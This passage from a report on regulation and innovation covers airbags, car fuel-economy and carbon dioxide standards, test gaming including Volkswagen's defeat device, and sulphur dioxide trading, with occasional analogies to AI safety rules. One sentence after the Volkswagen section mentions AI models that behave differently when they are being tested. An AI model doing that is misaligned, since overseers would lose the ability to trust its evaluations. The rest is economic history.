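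This came close to gaming the official crash test, because a detachable belt would protect the dummy but not a driver who had unhooked it. The agency concluded that it could no longer count on the rule to save many lives, and withdrew it.

The insurer State Farm challenged the withdrawal, and in 1983 the Supreme Court found it arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags.

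Dole's 1984 rule let carmakers choose which passive restraint to install. She feared that requiring airbags alone could "unnecessarily stifle innovation" in other restraints, so she gave carmakers extra credit for each car with an airbag. She also promised to drop the rule if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat belt laws by April 1989, but the rule went ahead. Chrysler made driver airbags standard in all its domestic cars in 1988. The three big Detroit companies sold just over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990.

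Abeles argues that the flexible wording was a mistake, and that airbags would have become cheaper sooner if the agency had required them from the start. This counts against the narrow version of the Porter hypothesis, but the main fault was that the standard tested how well a restraint worked in use but not how many people would keep using it. A standard that accounted for both could have left carmakers free to choose without rewarding the detachable belt.

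### Patents on airbags and seat belts

Lee and colleagues collected 6,357 American patents on car safety, including 2,342 on airbags and 1,483 on seat belts. Compliance cost was significantly linked to airbag patents, though not to emission-control patents. A 10 percent rise in spending on safety devices was associated with about 9 percent more airbag patents a year later. The estimate for seat belts was about 4 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

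The gap between the two estimates could also be due to chance. The spending figures also include the airbags themselves, so spending in the 1990s rose partly because carmakers were installing a device that buyers had come to want. Lee and colleagues present the link as evidence against the view that market forces brought about the airbag, but either regulation or demand could have produced that link.

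Their estimates for individual years, which hold costs and the general trend in car patents constant, are more informative. Airbag patenting was unusually high from 1971 to 1973, when carmakers faced a deadline. In 1971 it was about 2.6 times the level of the baseline years. It then fell below the baseline and stayed there until 1988, with a low of less than a tenth of the baseline in 1983. Seat belt patenting stayed high for most of the 1970s. Inventors apparently worked on airbags while they expected carmakers to need them, and kept working on belts once belts were enough to comply. A weak economy or an oil crisis would not easily explain why the two diverged.

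The rule's return in 1984 did not immediately revive airbag patenting. Among American firms, however, safety patents of all kinds were above the baseline from 1986 to 1990.

### Why the airbag took so long

Gerard and Lave emphasize how each agency carried out its rule, and they reject complexity and cost as explanations for why the catalyst and the airbag fared differently. The events of 1971 support their view. According to Abeles, carmakers also wanted relief from the pollution rules, but Ruckelshaus had already made clear that he could offer little. Lobbying over the airbag was more likely to succeed.

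But carmakers also won years of delay on emissions. The more important difference may be that the interim emission limits still gave them good reason to use catalysts, whereas the interlock let them comply without developing airbags.

Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a black box. General Motors could put an airbag in a car by 1973, but airbags were not ready for every car, and small cars and small passengers were particular problems. In experiments that General Motors sponsored at Wayne State University, airbags seriously injured or killed baboons, which stood in for children sitting out of position. Company engineers reported in 1972 that they had reduced the danger by changing the speed of inflation, the fabric and the way the bag unfolded, but airbags still killed children and small adults in low-speed crashes in the 1990s. This danger does not explain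 the long delay, however, because carmakers installed millions of airbags before they had solved the problem.

Carmakers had a better argument, which was that ordinary seat belts could save more lives than airbags. Four General Motors engineers reviewed 706 fatal crashes and judged that airbags alone would have saved 18 percent of the victims, while lap and shoulder belts would have saved 31 percent if everyone had worn them. An actuary at the insurer Allstate objected that the sample contained too many severe crashes. The Australian state of Victoria had shown that a law could get people to wear belts, as use rose to 75 percent in metropolitan areas after the state made them compulsory. At least twelve American state legislatures considered similar bills in 1972, but none passed one.

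The remaining explanation is that buyers did not care. John Graham, who published a history of car safety policy in 1989, concluded that market forces did more than regulation to bring airbags back. Surveys support his conclusion. Fewer than 10 percent of buyers ranked safety first among a car's qualities in the 1980s, compared with about a third in the late 1990s, though the figures come from different pollsters. Sales are stronger evidence. Automatic belts were still enough to satisfy the rule in 1990, yet American companies put airbags in a third of the cars they sold at home. Japanese companies put them in only 6 percent of the cars they sold in America that year, but in 54 percent by the 1992 model year.

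Demand in the early 1970s is harder to judge. In 1971 General Motors showed 630 recent car buyers several kinds of restraint, and about half preferred airbags even after hearing the price. A year later only 3 percent chose airbags in a Chrysler survey, but the survey listed many disadvantages for airbags and few for belts. Poor sales from 1974 to 1976 suggest that few people would pay for an airbag, although General Motors offered airbags only on larger cars, during an oil crisis, and did little to market them.

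Low sales also kept the price up. A 1988 study for the safety agency estimated that a driver airbag for the Ford Tempo would cost the buyer $815 if Ford made 25,000 a year, but $258 if it made 350,000. An optional safety device can therefore stay expensive because few people buy it. A rule can prevent this by guaranteeing a large market.

The agency's weak position best explains why General Motors lost its reason to continue tooling up for airbags in the 1970s. Demand best explains why carmakers chose airbags over automatic belts around 1990. But the rule contributed to that demand, because it put automatic belts in millions of cars and some buyers may have wanted an airbag mainly to avoid them.

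### Invention without deployment

John Hetrick applied for a patent on a car airbag in 1952, and General Motors was selling working airbags by 1974. Standard 208 would have looked like a success in the early 1970s if judged by its patents, but it was protecting almost nobody at the time.

Airbags saved lives once they were common, though fewer than officials had hoped. In 1977 the agency estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By August 2003, its running total of lives saved by airbags was 12,776, when just over half of the vehicles on the road had them on both sides. In *The dramatic failure of US safety policy*, Evans (2004) calculates that airbags reduced American road deaths by almost 5 percent in 2003. By then 49 states required people to wear seat belts, which left fewer deaths for airbags to prevent.

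The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst write that the agency had largely given up making rules by the mid-1980s and turned to recalling defective cars. When it returned to rulemaking in the 1990s, it mostly required carmakers to spread technologies that already existed. AI safety may also need rules that spread existing technologies. A developer could invent a strong safeguard, publish it and still leave it out of its products because it slows the model down and customers do not ask for it. If a rule had prompted the research, the weak version of the Porter hypothesis would hold, but the public would be no safer.

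## Fuel-economy and carbon dioxide standards for cars

The emission limits of the 1970s applied to every new car, but fuel-economy and carbon dioxide standards usually apply to the average of all the new cars a carmaker sells in a year. The United States has had such rules, the Corporate Average Fuel Economy standards, since 1978. Japan started its Top Runner programme in 1999, and the European Union adopted its first mandatory limit in 2009.

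American regulators have traditionally set standards in miles per gallon, and European regulators in grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. The two measures are nearly equivalent because no filter removes carbon dioxide from a car's exhaust, so a petrol or diesel car can emit less only by burning less fuel.

For most safety rules, it is hard to find out whether the official test result matches what happens outside the test, but it is fairly easy for these standards because drivers have to buy fuel and some companies record every purchase.

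### How a fleet average works

Suppose a company sells 500 small cars that emit 100 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre and 500 large cars that emit 180. Its cars average 140 grams, and the law limits the average to 130. The company can invent a much cleaner car, install technology that already exists, sell a different mix of cars or game the test. The table shows an example of each.

| What the company does | Cars sold and official emissions | Official average | Average on the road |
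|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 at 100 g, 500 at 180 g | 140 | 140 |
| Invents an electric car | 464 at 100 g, 464 at 180 g, 72 at 0 g | 130 | 130 |
| Installs existing technology in the large car | 500 at 100 g, 500 at 160 g | 130 | 130 |
| Sells more small cars | 625 at 100 g, 375 at 180 g | 130 | 130 |
| Games the test of the large car | 500 at 100 g, 500 at 160 g | 130 | 140 |

To change the mix, the company would cut the price of the small car and raise the price of the large one. It could also make the large car lighter or less powerful. The electric car counts as zero because the test covers only what leaves the exhaust pipe. With 72 electric cars, the company can leave its other 928 cars unchanged. Gaming also satisfies the law, but the cars on the road emit as much as before.

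A fleet average is a very flexible performance standard, the kind of regulation that encourages innovation according to the narrow version of the Porter hypothesis. But a carmaker will choose the cheapest way to comply, which may not be the one legislators intended.

The European limit of 130 grams took full effect in 2015. A company that missed it had to pay €5 per car for the first gram of excess, rising to €95 for each gram above 134. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, calculates that a company whose cars emitted 146 grams, the average in 2007, would have owed €1,280 on every car. The average car sold for €22,250.

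The limit also depended on weight. If *q* is the number of cars of a given model that a company sells, *e* the model's official emissions and *w* its weight in kilograms, the rule was

Σ *q* [*e* − 0.046(*w* − 1370)] / Σ *q* ≤ 130.

A car that weighed 100 kilograms more could emit 4.6 grams more. Germany, whose companies make heavy cars, had lobbied for a weight-based allowance, while France and Italy wanted the same limit for everyone. The allowance made selling smaller cars a less effective way to comply, because a lighter fleet faced a tighter limit.

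### Engineering progress without better fuel economy

American carmakers kept improving their technology even when the standards stood still. Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, measured this progress with data on nearly every model sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006. In simplified form, he estimated

log(miles per gallon) = *T* + *a* log(weight) + *b* log(horsepower) + *c* log(torque),

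where *T* is a separate term for each year. A rise in *T* means that a car of the same weight and power goes further on a gallon. For passenger cars, Knittel found that a 10 percent cut in weight went with about 4 percent better fuel economy, and a 10 percent cut in horsepower with nearly 3 percent.

The fuel economy of cars and light trucks rose by 15 percent between 1980 and 2006. It could have risen by nearly 60 percent if the vehicles had stayed as heavy and as powerful as they were in 1980, but carmakers used most of the technical progress to make them faster and heavier. The average horsepower of new passenger cars rose by 80 percent between 1980 and 2004. Buyers also moved to light trucks, such as pickups and sport utility vehicles, which had a laxer standard. Light trucks grew from about 20 percent of sales in 1980 to more than half in 2004.

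Progress was fastest in the early 1980s, at about 3.5 percent a year for passenger cars, compared with an average of just under 2 percent over the whole period. The car standard was rising quickly, from 18 miles per gallon in 1978 to 27.5 in 1985, but petrol was also expensive. Knittel compared each year's progress with both and found a more reliable link with the price of petrol than with the standard. For light trucks, he found no significant link between the standard and progress. He had only 26 yearly observations, so this is weak evidence that the standard sped up progress.

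The fuel-economy standard for passenger cars did not rise between 1990 and the end of Knittel's data, and petrol was cheap for most of that time, so carmakers had little reason to use better engines to save fuel. AI developers face a similar choice when a more efficient way of running a model frees computing power, which they can use for a more capable model or for more safety checks.

### Fuel prices and patents

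Knittel's method shows how good the cars were, but it cannot separate new inventions from older ones that were spreading through the industry. Patents are better for that. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) sorted car patents into clean ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and dirty ones, for the internal combustion engine. They called the dirty patents that cover ways to make the engine burn less fuel grey. They counted only inventions with patents in the United States, Europe and Japan, which excluded most of the trivial ones and left 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents from 1978 to 2005.

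The researchers wanted to know whether high fuel prices led inventors to shift towards clean technology. Since carmakers sell in many countries, the researchers calculated a separate fuel price for each of the 3,412 companies and individual inventors in the analysis. They averaged fuel prices across countries, giving more weight to larger economies and to countries where the company or inventor had taken out more of their earlier patents. A company with most of its patents in Germany would respond mainly to German prices.

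A 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and about 6 percent fewer dirty ones the following year. This is an example of what Hicks called induced innovation, and it matters for policy because taxes explain much of the difference in fuel prices between countries.

Aghion and colleagues also found that companies tend to keep developing the kind of technology they already have patents in. A company with a 10 percent larger stock of clean patents went on to produce about 3 percent more new clean patents, while a company with a 10 percent larger stock of dirty patents produced nearly 6 percent more new dirty ones. This makes it hard to shift an industry to clean technology, but a policy that promotes clean technology could have effects that outlast it.

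### Standards and electric cars

Emission rules had no measurable effect in that study, but its index of those rules covered limits on tailpipe pollutants rather than fuel use. *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* (Rozendaal and Vollebergh, 2025) repeated the analysis for 2000 to 2016 with standards that cover fuel use or carbon dioxide. The sample contained 34,622 inventions from 3,646 patent holders. Most of the companies were parts suppliers or research firms rather than carmakers, much as in the early years of the catalytic converter.

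Their main improvement was a better measure of stringency. Two earlier studies had used the level of the standard in force and found no effect on green patents. But for most of the years in those studies the standards were not binding on the average company, and lawmakers usually announce a new target years before it applies, which is when research has to start. Rozendaal and Vollebergh therefore calculated

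stringency = (current average emissions − announced target) / years left,

and set it to zero if the target was voluntary or the average carmaker already met it. In 2009, for example, new European cars emitted 145.7 grams per kilometre on average, and the Union had just announced its target of 130 grams for 2015. The average carmaker had to cut 15.7 grams in six years, so stringency was about 2.6 grams a year. By this measure, American standards had no force for the average company until 2010.

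The next table gives the estimated change in patents one year after a 10 percent rise in each of three variables. "Weak" marks estimates significant only at the 10 percent level, and a dash means no significant effect. The researchers added one to stringency before taking logarithms because it was often zero, so a 10 percent rise in stringency means, for example, going from 2 to 2.3 grams a year.

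| Type of patent | Stricter standard | Higher fuel tax | Higher fuel price before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All clean** | +1.9% | +2.8% | – |
| Electric | +3.0% | – | – |
| Hydrogen and fuel cells | +2.2% | – | – |
| Hybrid | – | −3.8% (weak) | −22% |
| **All dirty** | – | – | −5.8% (weak) |
| Grey (more efficient engines) | +1.2% (weak) | – | – |
| Other combustion engine | – | – | −10% |

Standards had the clearest effect on electric and hydrogen cars, the most radical technologies. This effect held up when the researchers changed their methods, while the effect of fuel taxes was much more sensitive to such changes. Carmakers could have met every standard announced in those years with better combustion engines, so the standards did not force them to invent electric cars. Rozendaal and Vollebergh think mild standards lead companies to adopt available technology, and only a strong push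 makes radical research worthwhile.

A rule can therefore redirect innovation, although these standards mostly added to it. They raised the number of clean patents with no sign of reducing research on combustion engines. This is some evidence that research done for a regulator does not displace other work, but patent counts would not show a company dropping research in an unrelated field.

The effect was moderate. Rozendaal and Vollebergh estimate that without any standards there would have been 2,041 fewer clean patents from 2001 to 2016, out of 16,146, or about one in eight. They consider this a lower bound because each invention also makes later ones easier.

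The estimate could still be too high if lawmakers tightened the standards because they already expected electric cars to succeed. The researchers doubt this because the largest increases in stringency came between 2009 and 2013, when there were hardly any electric cars on the road, and California had by then relaxed its targets for zero-emission cars several times because carmakers kept missing them. These reasons are good but not conclusive. On balance, the study supports the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, and more directly than the evidence on catalytic converters, because it compares companies that faced different degrees of pressure in the same year.

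### In the laboratory and on the road

The European standard also appeared to work quickly. Official emissions from new cars fell by 14 percent between 2007 and 2011, from 147 to 126 grams, and most carmakers met the limit four years early. Reynaert found that carmakers had not switched to selling smaller or less powerful cars. Average weight and horsepower rose slightly, and the share of diesel cars did not change. By the official figures, the whole improvement came from better technology.

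The official figures came from a laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle, in which a professional driver takes the car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2019) compared these figures with the records of a Dutch fuel-card company. Drivers entered their mileage each time they filled up, so the records show how far each car went and how much fuel it used. They cover more than 250,000 drivers and 66 million visits to filling stations between 2004 and 2015.

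For cars built before 2007, the gap between fuel consumption on the road and in the laboratory was small and fairly stable. It then grew with each newer generation of cars the researchers studied, and averaged more than 50 percent for 2014 models. At that average, a car officially rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres would have used more than 7.5. Reynaert and Sallee conclude that about 65 percent of the apparent gains since the policy began were false. Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have taken less care to save it than other people. But that would have widened the gap for older cars too, and does not easily explain why it grew.

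Reynaert used the same road data to separate real technological improvement from gaming. After the European Commission announced the standard in 2007, official emissions for a car of given size and power fell about 2.4 percentage points a year faster than before, but emissions on the road fell only about 0.7 points a year faster. So roughly 30 percent of the extra improvement was real, and the rest was gaming.

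Carmakers had many ways to improve a test result. They paid the laboratories that ran the tests, and the rules did not expressly forbid modifying the test car. They removed optional equipment to save weight, taped over the seams in the bodywork, took off the side mirrors and pumped up the tyres. They could also tune the engine to the exact speeds and accelerations of the test.

The test had supplied the figures on consumer labels for about a decade before 2007 without a large gap opening up. It became unreliable when fines and taxes began to depend on it. Reynaert and Sallee cite Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

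Other policies changed at the same time, including car taxes in France, Germany and Spain, so Reynaert built a model of the car market to isolate the effect of the standard. In the model, the standard cut actual emissions by 5 percent, against a target of 18 percent. Without the allowance for heavy cars, the cut would have been 11 percent, because carmakers would also have sold more small cars.

The model's results do not support the strong version of the Porter hypothesis. Carmakers' profits fell, buyers got less value from their cars, and the carbon savings were worth less than these losses. The policy had a slight net benefit only when Reynaert also counted reductions in local pollution, congestion and accident risk, and the unexpected gains to buyers who had paid too little attention to future fuel bills when choosing a car. In a short summary of the work, Reynaert argues that better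 enforcement would have raised costs further but made the policy worthwhile.

Reynaert and Sallee calculate that gaming also benefited car buyers, even when the false ratings fooled them, because honest compliance would have made cars more expensive. The extra emissions harmed everyone else. A regulator therefore cannot count on customers to report evasion that benefits them.

### Volkswagen

The most notorious case of test gaming involved nitrogen oxides rather than carbon dioxide. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with a defeat device, software that recognised an official test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and turned them down at other times. According to the Environmental Protection Agency, the cars' nitrogen oxide emissions on the road were up to 40 times the American limit.

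Outsiders discovered this more or less by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could be as clean as the American versions seemed to be. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. After more than a year of questions from American regulators, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had cheated. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

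The engineers succeeded because they measured the cars in ordinary use, where there was no test for the software to detect. The same approach would suit AI models that behave differently when they are being tested.

In 2017 Europe began replacing its laboratory test with a longer and faster one that had stricter rules on how carmakers prepare the car. New models also had to pass a road test for nitrogen oxides, although they could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to check cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

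New cars now also record their fuel use, which gives regulators data similar to the Dutch fuel-card records for the whole market. In 2024 the Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars from 2021 emitted about 20 percent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the new test. For plug-in hybrids, which run on both petrol and a rechargeable battery, real emissions were about three and a half times the official figure, largely because owners charged them less often than assumed in the test. Better testing has narrowed the gap for ordinary cars, but carmakers still get credit for savings that depend on how people use the car.

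### The American rollback

The United States has recently removed most of the pressure its standards put on carmakers. In July 2025 President Trump signed a budget law that cut the fine for missing the fuel-economy standard to zero. The safety agency that enforces the standard then told carmakers it would not collect fines for any model year from 2022 onwards. In December 2025 the government proposed lowering the target for 2031 from about 50 miles per gallon to about 34.5. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and repealed the greenhouse gas standards for cars based on that finding.

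Carmakers soon changed their plans. In October 2025 General Motors announced a $1.6 billion charge for cutting back its electric car business, citing both the weaker emission rules and the end of tax credits for buyers. In December Ford announced charges of $19.5 billion, stopped making its electric F-150 pickup and shifted investment towards hybrids and petrol vehicles.

These decisions show how quickly companies respond when a rule loses its force, but they don't clearly show the effect on research. They mainly concern factories and car models, and Ford kept working on a cheaper electric car. The tax credit of up to $7,500 had also expired at the end of September 2025, which would have reduced sales of electric cars under any standard. It will take several years for patents to show whether inventors have changed what they work on.

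Rozendaal and Vollebergh's results suggest that clean research will slow but not collapse. A standard without a fine is close to a voluntary one, which they count as having no stringency. But they attribute only about a quarter of the extra clean patents to American standards, and about half to Japanese ones. A company that sells cars in several countries still has to prepare for the strictest of their rules, wherever its laboratories are.

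## Sulphur dioxide rules for power plants

Fuel-economy standards have always let carmakers choose how to comply, so they cannot show whether a more prescriptive rule would have led to less innovation. American rules on sulphur dioxide from power plants allow a closer comparison. From 1979 they in effect forced every new coal plant to install one device, the scrubber. In 1990 Congress dropped that requirement and let power companies cut emissions however they liked. The industry and the pollutant stayed the same, so the change is a good test of the narrow version of the Porter hypothesis, although the rule's flexibility was not the only thing that changed in 1990.

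### Why new plants needed scrubbers

Coal contains sulphur, which burns to form sulphur dioxide, an irritating gas that also causes acid rain. A scrubber removes this gas before the exhaust reaches the chimney. In the most common type, the exhaust passes through a spray of water and powdered limestone. The limestone binds the sulphur dioxide, and the waste can be turned into gypsum for wallboard.

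*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) reports that London power stations used scrubbers as early as 1926, but only three commercial units were running at American power plants in 1971. It was cheaper for power companies to build taller chimneys to spread the gas, buy coal with less sulphur, or wash some of the sulphur out before burning the coal.

The first national rule for new plants, set in 1971, was a performance standard that limited emissions to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. A plant burning very low-sulphur coal could meet it without a scrubber, while a plant burning high-sulphur coal had to remove up to 85 percent of the gas. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to require a percentage reduction instead. Under the agency's 1979 rule, a new plant had to remove 70 to 90 percent of the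 sulphur dioxide that its coal would otherwise produce, however clean the coal was. Washing coal removes less than 30 percent of the sulphur, so companies had to build scrubbers, and the rule was in effect a technology standard. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* describes the change as a political victory for producers of high-sulphur coal in the East over producers of low-sulphur coal in the West.

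Old plants were exempt unless their owners substantially modified them. Many owners therefore kept them running instead of building new ones, and scrubber makers sold fewer units than they had expected.

### Tradable permits

The 1990 law also covered old plants. It applied to about 260 of the dirtiest generating units from 1995 and, in a second phase, to more than 2,000 units from 2000. Each unit needed a permit (officially an "allowance") for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emitted. The government gave out a fixed number of permits, which companies could buy and sell. In the second phase it gave out 8.95 million a year, about half the tonnage emitted in 1980. According to Swift (2001), the government monitored emissions and fined companies $2,000 for each ton they emitted without a permit.

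Suppose two plants would each emit 20,000 tons a year without controls, and each receives 10,000 permits. Plant A can remove sulphur dioxide for $200 a ton with a scrubber that captures 90 percent. Plant B would have to pay $500 a ton because of its awkward layout. If they can trade, they agree on a price of $350 per permit. In the last column, Plant A has a better scrubber that captures 95 percent at the same cost per ton.

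| | No trading | Trading | Trading with a better scrubber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A emits (tons) | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Plant B emits (tons) | 10,000 | 18,000 | 19,000 |
| **Total emissions (tons)** | **20,000** | **20,000** | **20,000** |
| Plant A's cost, less permit sales | $2.0 million | $0.8 million | $0.65 million |
| Plant B's cost, including permits | $5.0 million | $3.8 million | $3.65 million |
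| **Total cost** | **$7.0 million** | **$4.6 million** | **$4.3 million** |

Trading saves $2.4 million because the plant with the lower costs makes most of the emissions cuts. It also gives Plant A's owner a reason to buy the better scrubber, which frees another 1,000 permits to sell. Under the 1979 rule, a company whose scrubber already removed the required 90 percent had nothing to gain from removing more.

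### Patents before 1990

Taylor and colleagues traced the development of scrubbers through patents, cost records, conference papers and interviews. They found 2,681 relevant patents from 1887 to 1997 by searching the classes that the responsible patent examiner used. A separate keyword search of patents granted from 1975 to 1996 produced 1,237.

In most years before 1970, inventors filed no more than four patents for sulphur dioxide controls, although the federal government had funded research since 1955. After Congress ordered national air quality standards in 1970, they filed at least 76 a year. A study of nitrogen oxide controls that Hounshell co-wrote found a similar pattern in Japan, Germany and the United States, where innovation came only after strict rules.

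The researchers also found that the timing of laws, including a bill that Congress debated but did not pass, accounted for 64 percent of the variation in the keyword patents, while public research spending accounted for almost none. The 64 percent may be too high, because the researchers relied on their own judgment of when each law was likely to have affected inventors. The jump in patents after 1970 is stronger evidence that the laws had an effect.

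In 1987 the Senate made a serious attempt to pass a law on acid rain. The bill failed, but patenting peaked the following year, a rare visible example of inventors responding to a rule they expected. Experts told Taylor and colleagues that inventors had been preparing for the law. They worked on cheap devices that removed a moderate share of the sulphur dioxide, because they expected every power plant to need one. The 1990 law instead let old plants switch to cleaner coal, which destroyed most of the market for those devices. A pending AI bill could likewise prompt developers to work on safeguards that the final law does not reward.

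Taylor and colleagues considered whether a government could induce innovation by threatening rules it never passed. They rejected the idea because companies would eventually stop believing the threats.

The 1979 rule changed what inventors worked on. Patents for cleaning coal before burning it dropped sharply, as critics of prescriptive rules would expect, because cleaned coal could no longer satisfy the rule. But scrubbers improved a great deal. Early ones corroded and clogged so badly that crews sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. Records from 88 power plants show that operating costs fell by about 17 percent each time the total electricity from plants with scrubbers doubled. The cost of building a standard scrubber halved in about twenty years. Some of this progress came from operating experience. For example, power companies put trained chemical operators in charge of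 scrubbers that boiler crews had run on the side.

### Fewer patents but cleaner exhaust

In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, Popp (2001) noted that scrubber patents became less common after 1990, although economic theory predicted more innovation under tradable permits. He suspected that counting patents missed a change in what the inventions did, so he matched patents with data on 180 scrubbers at American coal plants.

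The requirement to remove 90 percent visibly affected what companies bought. Of the 41 scrubbers installed under the 1979 rule, 18 removed exactly 90 percent and only seven removed more. Of the 26 that entered service from 1990 and were not subject to the older federal rules for new plants, 19 removed at least 95 percent. Going from 90 to 95 percent halves the sulphur dioxide that escapes.

To estimate how much patents contributed, Popp calculated the stock of knowledge available in each year. A patent granted *s* years earlier counted for

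e^(−0.1*s*) × (1 − e^(−0.25(*s*+1))).

The first part of the formula shrinks as the invention becomes outdated, and the second grows as other engineers learn about it, so a patent has the most weight after four years. Popp then compared this weighted stock of patents with the performance of new scrubbers, allowing for the price of low-sulphur coal and the rules each plant faced.

| Effect of one patent after four years | Granted before the 1990s | Granted in the 1990s |
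|---|---|---|
| Share of sulphur dioxide removed | +0.0003 percentage points | +0.024 percentage points |
| Yearly operating cost of a scrubber | −$4,077 | −$6,445 |

The average scrubber cost about $3 million a year to run. In the 1980s there were around 71 patents a year, and each year's inventions cut that cost by nearly a tenth but did almost nothing to increase the share of sulphur dioxide removed. In the 1990s there were about 66 a year, and each year's patents raised that share by about 1.6 percentage points. Only the trading system of the 1990s gave inventors a financial reason to improve removal as well as cost. An AI rule that required filters to catch 90 percent of dangerous requests could likewise make filters cheaper without making them catch more.

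Taylor and colleagues disagree with Popp about when scrubbers improved. They found that the best scrubbers already removed 95 percent of sulphur dioxide by 1989, and that most of the gains in cost and performance came before emissions trading. Popp's data include 15 scrubbers from the earlier regimes that removed at least 95 percent. Trading may therefore have mainly led companies to buy scrubbers that manufacturers could already build.

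Popp's statistics cannot rule this out. The stock of 1990s patents he used grew throughout the decade, so it would also reflect any other steady change in what companies bought. There is strong evidence that trading changed purchases, but weaker evidence that it changed inventions.

The fall in patenting does not refute the narrow version of the hypothesis either. By 1990 scrubbers were a mature technology with less left to invent. The new law was also not very strict for an individual plant. Its second phase allowed old plants an average of 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units, the same rate the government had required of new plants in 1971. Because a milder, flexible rule replaced a strict, prescriptive one, the patent counts cannot separate the effects of flexibility and stringency.

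### Cheaper coal and cheaper compliance

Cutting sulphur dioxide cost much less than expected. Analysts had predicted a permit price of $250 to $350 a ton for the first phase, but it fell to around $100. Burtraw (2000), in *Innovation Under the Tradable Sulfur Dioxide Emission Permits Program*, found that removing one more ton cost less than half of what most analyses had assumed. He puts the total cost "40–140% lower" than forecasts. A cost can't be more than 100 percent lower, so he presumably means that some forecasts were 140 percent above the actual cost.

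Much of the saving came from low-sulphur coal, which became cheaper to carry from the West to distant power plants after the government deregulated the railways and they competed for business. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) calls this an unanticipated source of the programme's low cost. Switching fuels accounted for about 55 percent of the emission cuts in 1995, and scrubbers for the rest. The use of scrubbers was partly due to politics. The law set aside 3.5 million extra permits to subsidise them and protect states that mined high-sulphur coal, as Resources' *Trading Emissions to Clean the Air* explains.

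Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, estimated that cheaper low-sulphur coal and technical progress together cut the marginal cost of reducing emissions by more than half. By Popp's account of their results, technical progress accounted for only about a fifth of the fall between 1985 and 1995. They expected trading to save $700 million to $800 million a year in the long run, and about twice as much compared with compulsory scrubbers. But companies missed most of the gains from trade in the first two years. Costs had already fallen while few companies were trading, as Burtraw (1996) pointed out in *Cost Savings Sans Allowance Trades*, so the freedom to choose a method was worth a lot even to companies that never bought a permit.

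Burtraw credits innovation with a large part of the savings, but he counts more than patented inventions as innovation. For example, plant operators learned to blend different kinds of coal, and fuel suppliers changed how they worked. Some of these changes were under way before the law, but he thinks trading sped them up and let companies take full advantage of them.

Ambec and colleagues report that the law also led companies to move responsibility for compliance from engineers and chemists to senior executives, such as financial vice-presidents, who treated permits as assets. Engineers under a scrubber mandate would focus on making the scrubber work, but executives with permits to manage could compare the cost of a scrubber with that of a coal contract or permits from another company. This helped companies find the cheapest way to comply, which was often an existing product.

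### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

Popp considers the inventions of the 1990s better for the environment because they made scrubbers remove more sulphur dioxide. In the numerical example, however, total emissions stay at 20,000 tons when Plant A gets its better scrubber, because Plant B buys and uses the extra permits. Under a fixed cap, better technology makes the limit cheaper to meet, but it makes the air cleaner only if companies leave permits unused or the government lowers the cap.

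The law professor David Driesen argues that permit trading can even weaken the incentive to innovate. It encourages plants with low costs to cut emissions by more than their share, but it also lets plants with high costs cut less. Once the high-cost plants have enough permits, nobody will pay the others to improve further. Taylor and colleagues accept this argument and prefer a performance standard that every plant has to meet.

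As long as permits have a price, a plant gains from every ton of sulphur dioxide it avoids emitting, which is a stronger incentive than a performance standard offers. But the price falls as better ways to cut emissions spread, so innovation gradually reduces the reward for further innovation.

A fixed charge on pollution avoids that problem. Sweden introduced one in 1992 for nitrogen oxides from large combustion plants. According to the IEA's *Nitrogen Oxides (NOx) Charge*, the charge is based on measured emissions and rose to 50 kronor per kilogram in 2008. A plant that cuts its emissions by ten tonnes a year avoids 500,000 kronor in charges, however clean it already is. The government returns the money to the plants in proportion to the energy they produce, which makes a high charge easier for the industry to accept. Plants with high emissions per unit of energy lose money overall, while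 those with low emissions gain.

Ambec and colleagues describe a study of 114 Swedish plants between 1990 and 1996 that found large reductions at little or no cost, mostly from learning and better technology. This supports Porter's view that companies overlook cheap improvements until a rule makes them look. The study did not include similar plants under a cap, so it does not show that the charge worked better than permits would have.

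A charge also requires a measurable quantity. Swedish plants pay for each kilogram of pollutant they emit, but nobody can yet measure the danger from an AI model in comparable units. Taylor and colleagues suggest keeping up the pressure another way, by revisiting a standard about every five years and tightening it as technology improves. That would be easier to apply to AI, although it would give developers the motive Jaffe and Palmer mention for holding back better methods.

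## Statistical evidence across industries

Historians tend to write about rules that changed something, so catalytic converters, airbags and scrubbers may not be typical. Economists have tested the Porter hypothesis more broadly by comparing many industries, companies or countries. Most of their studies support the weak version, although the effects are usually modest. The strong version generally does not hold for individual companies, and the evidence on the narrow version is mixed.

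### Research spending and patents

Jaffe and Palmer studied American manufacturing industries from 1975 to 1991 to see whether they did more research after compliance became more expensive. In simplified form, they estimated

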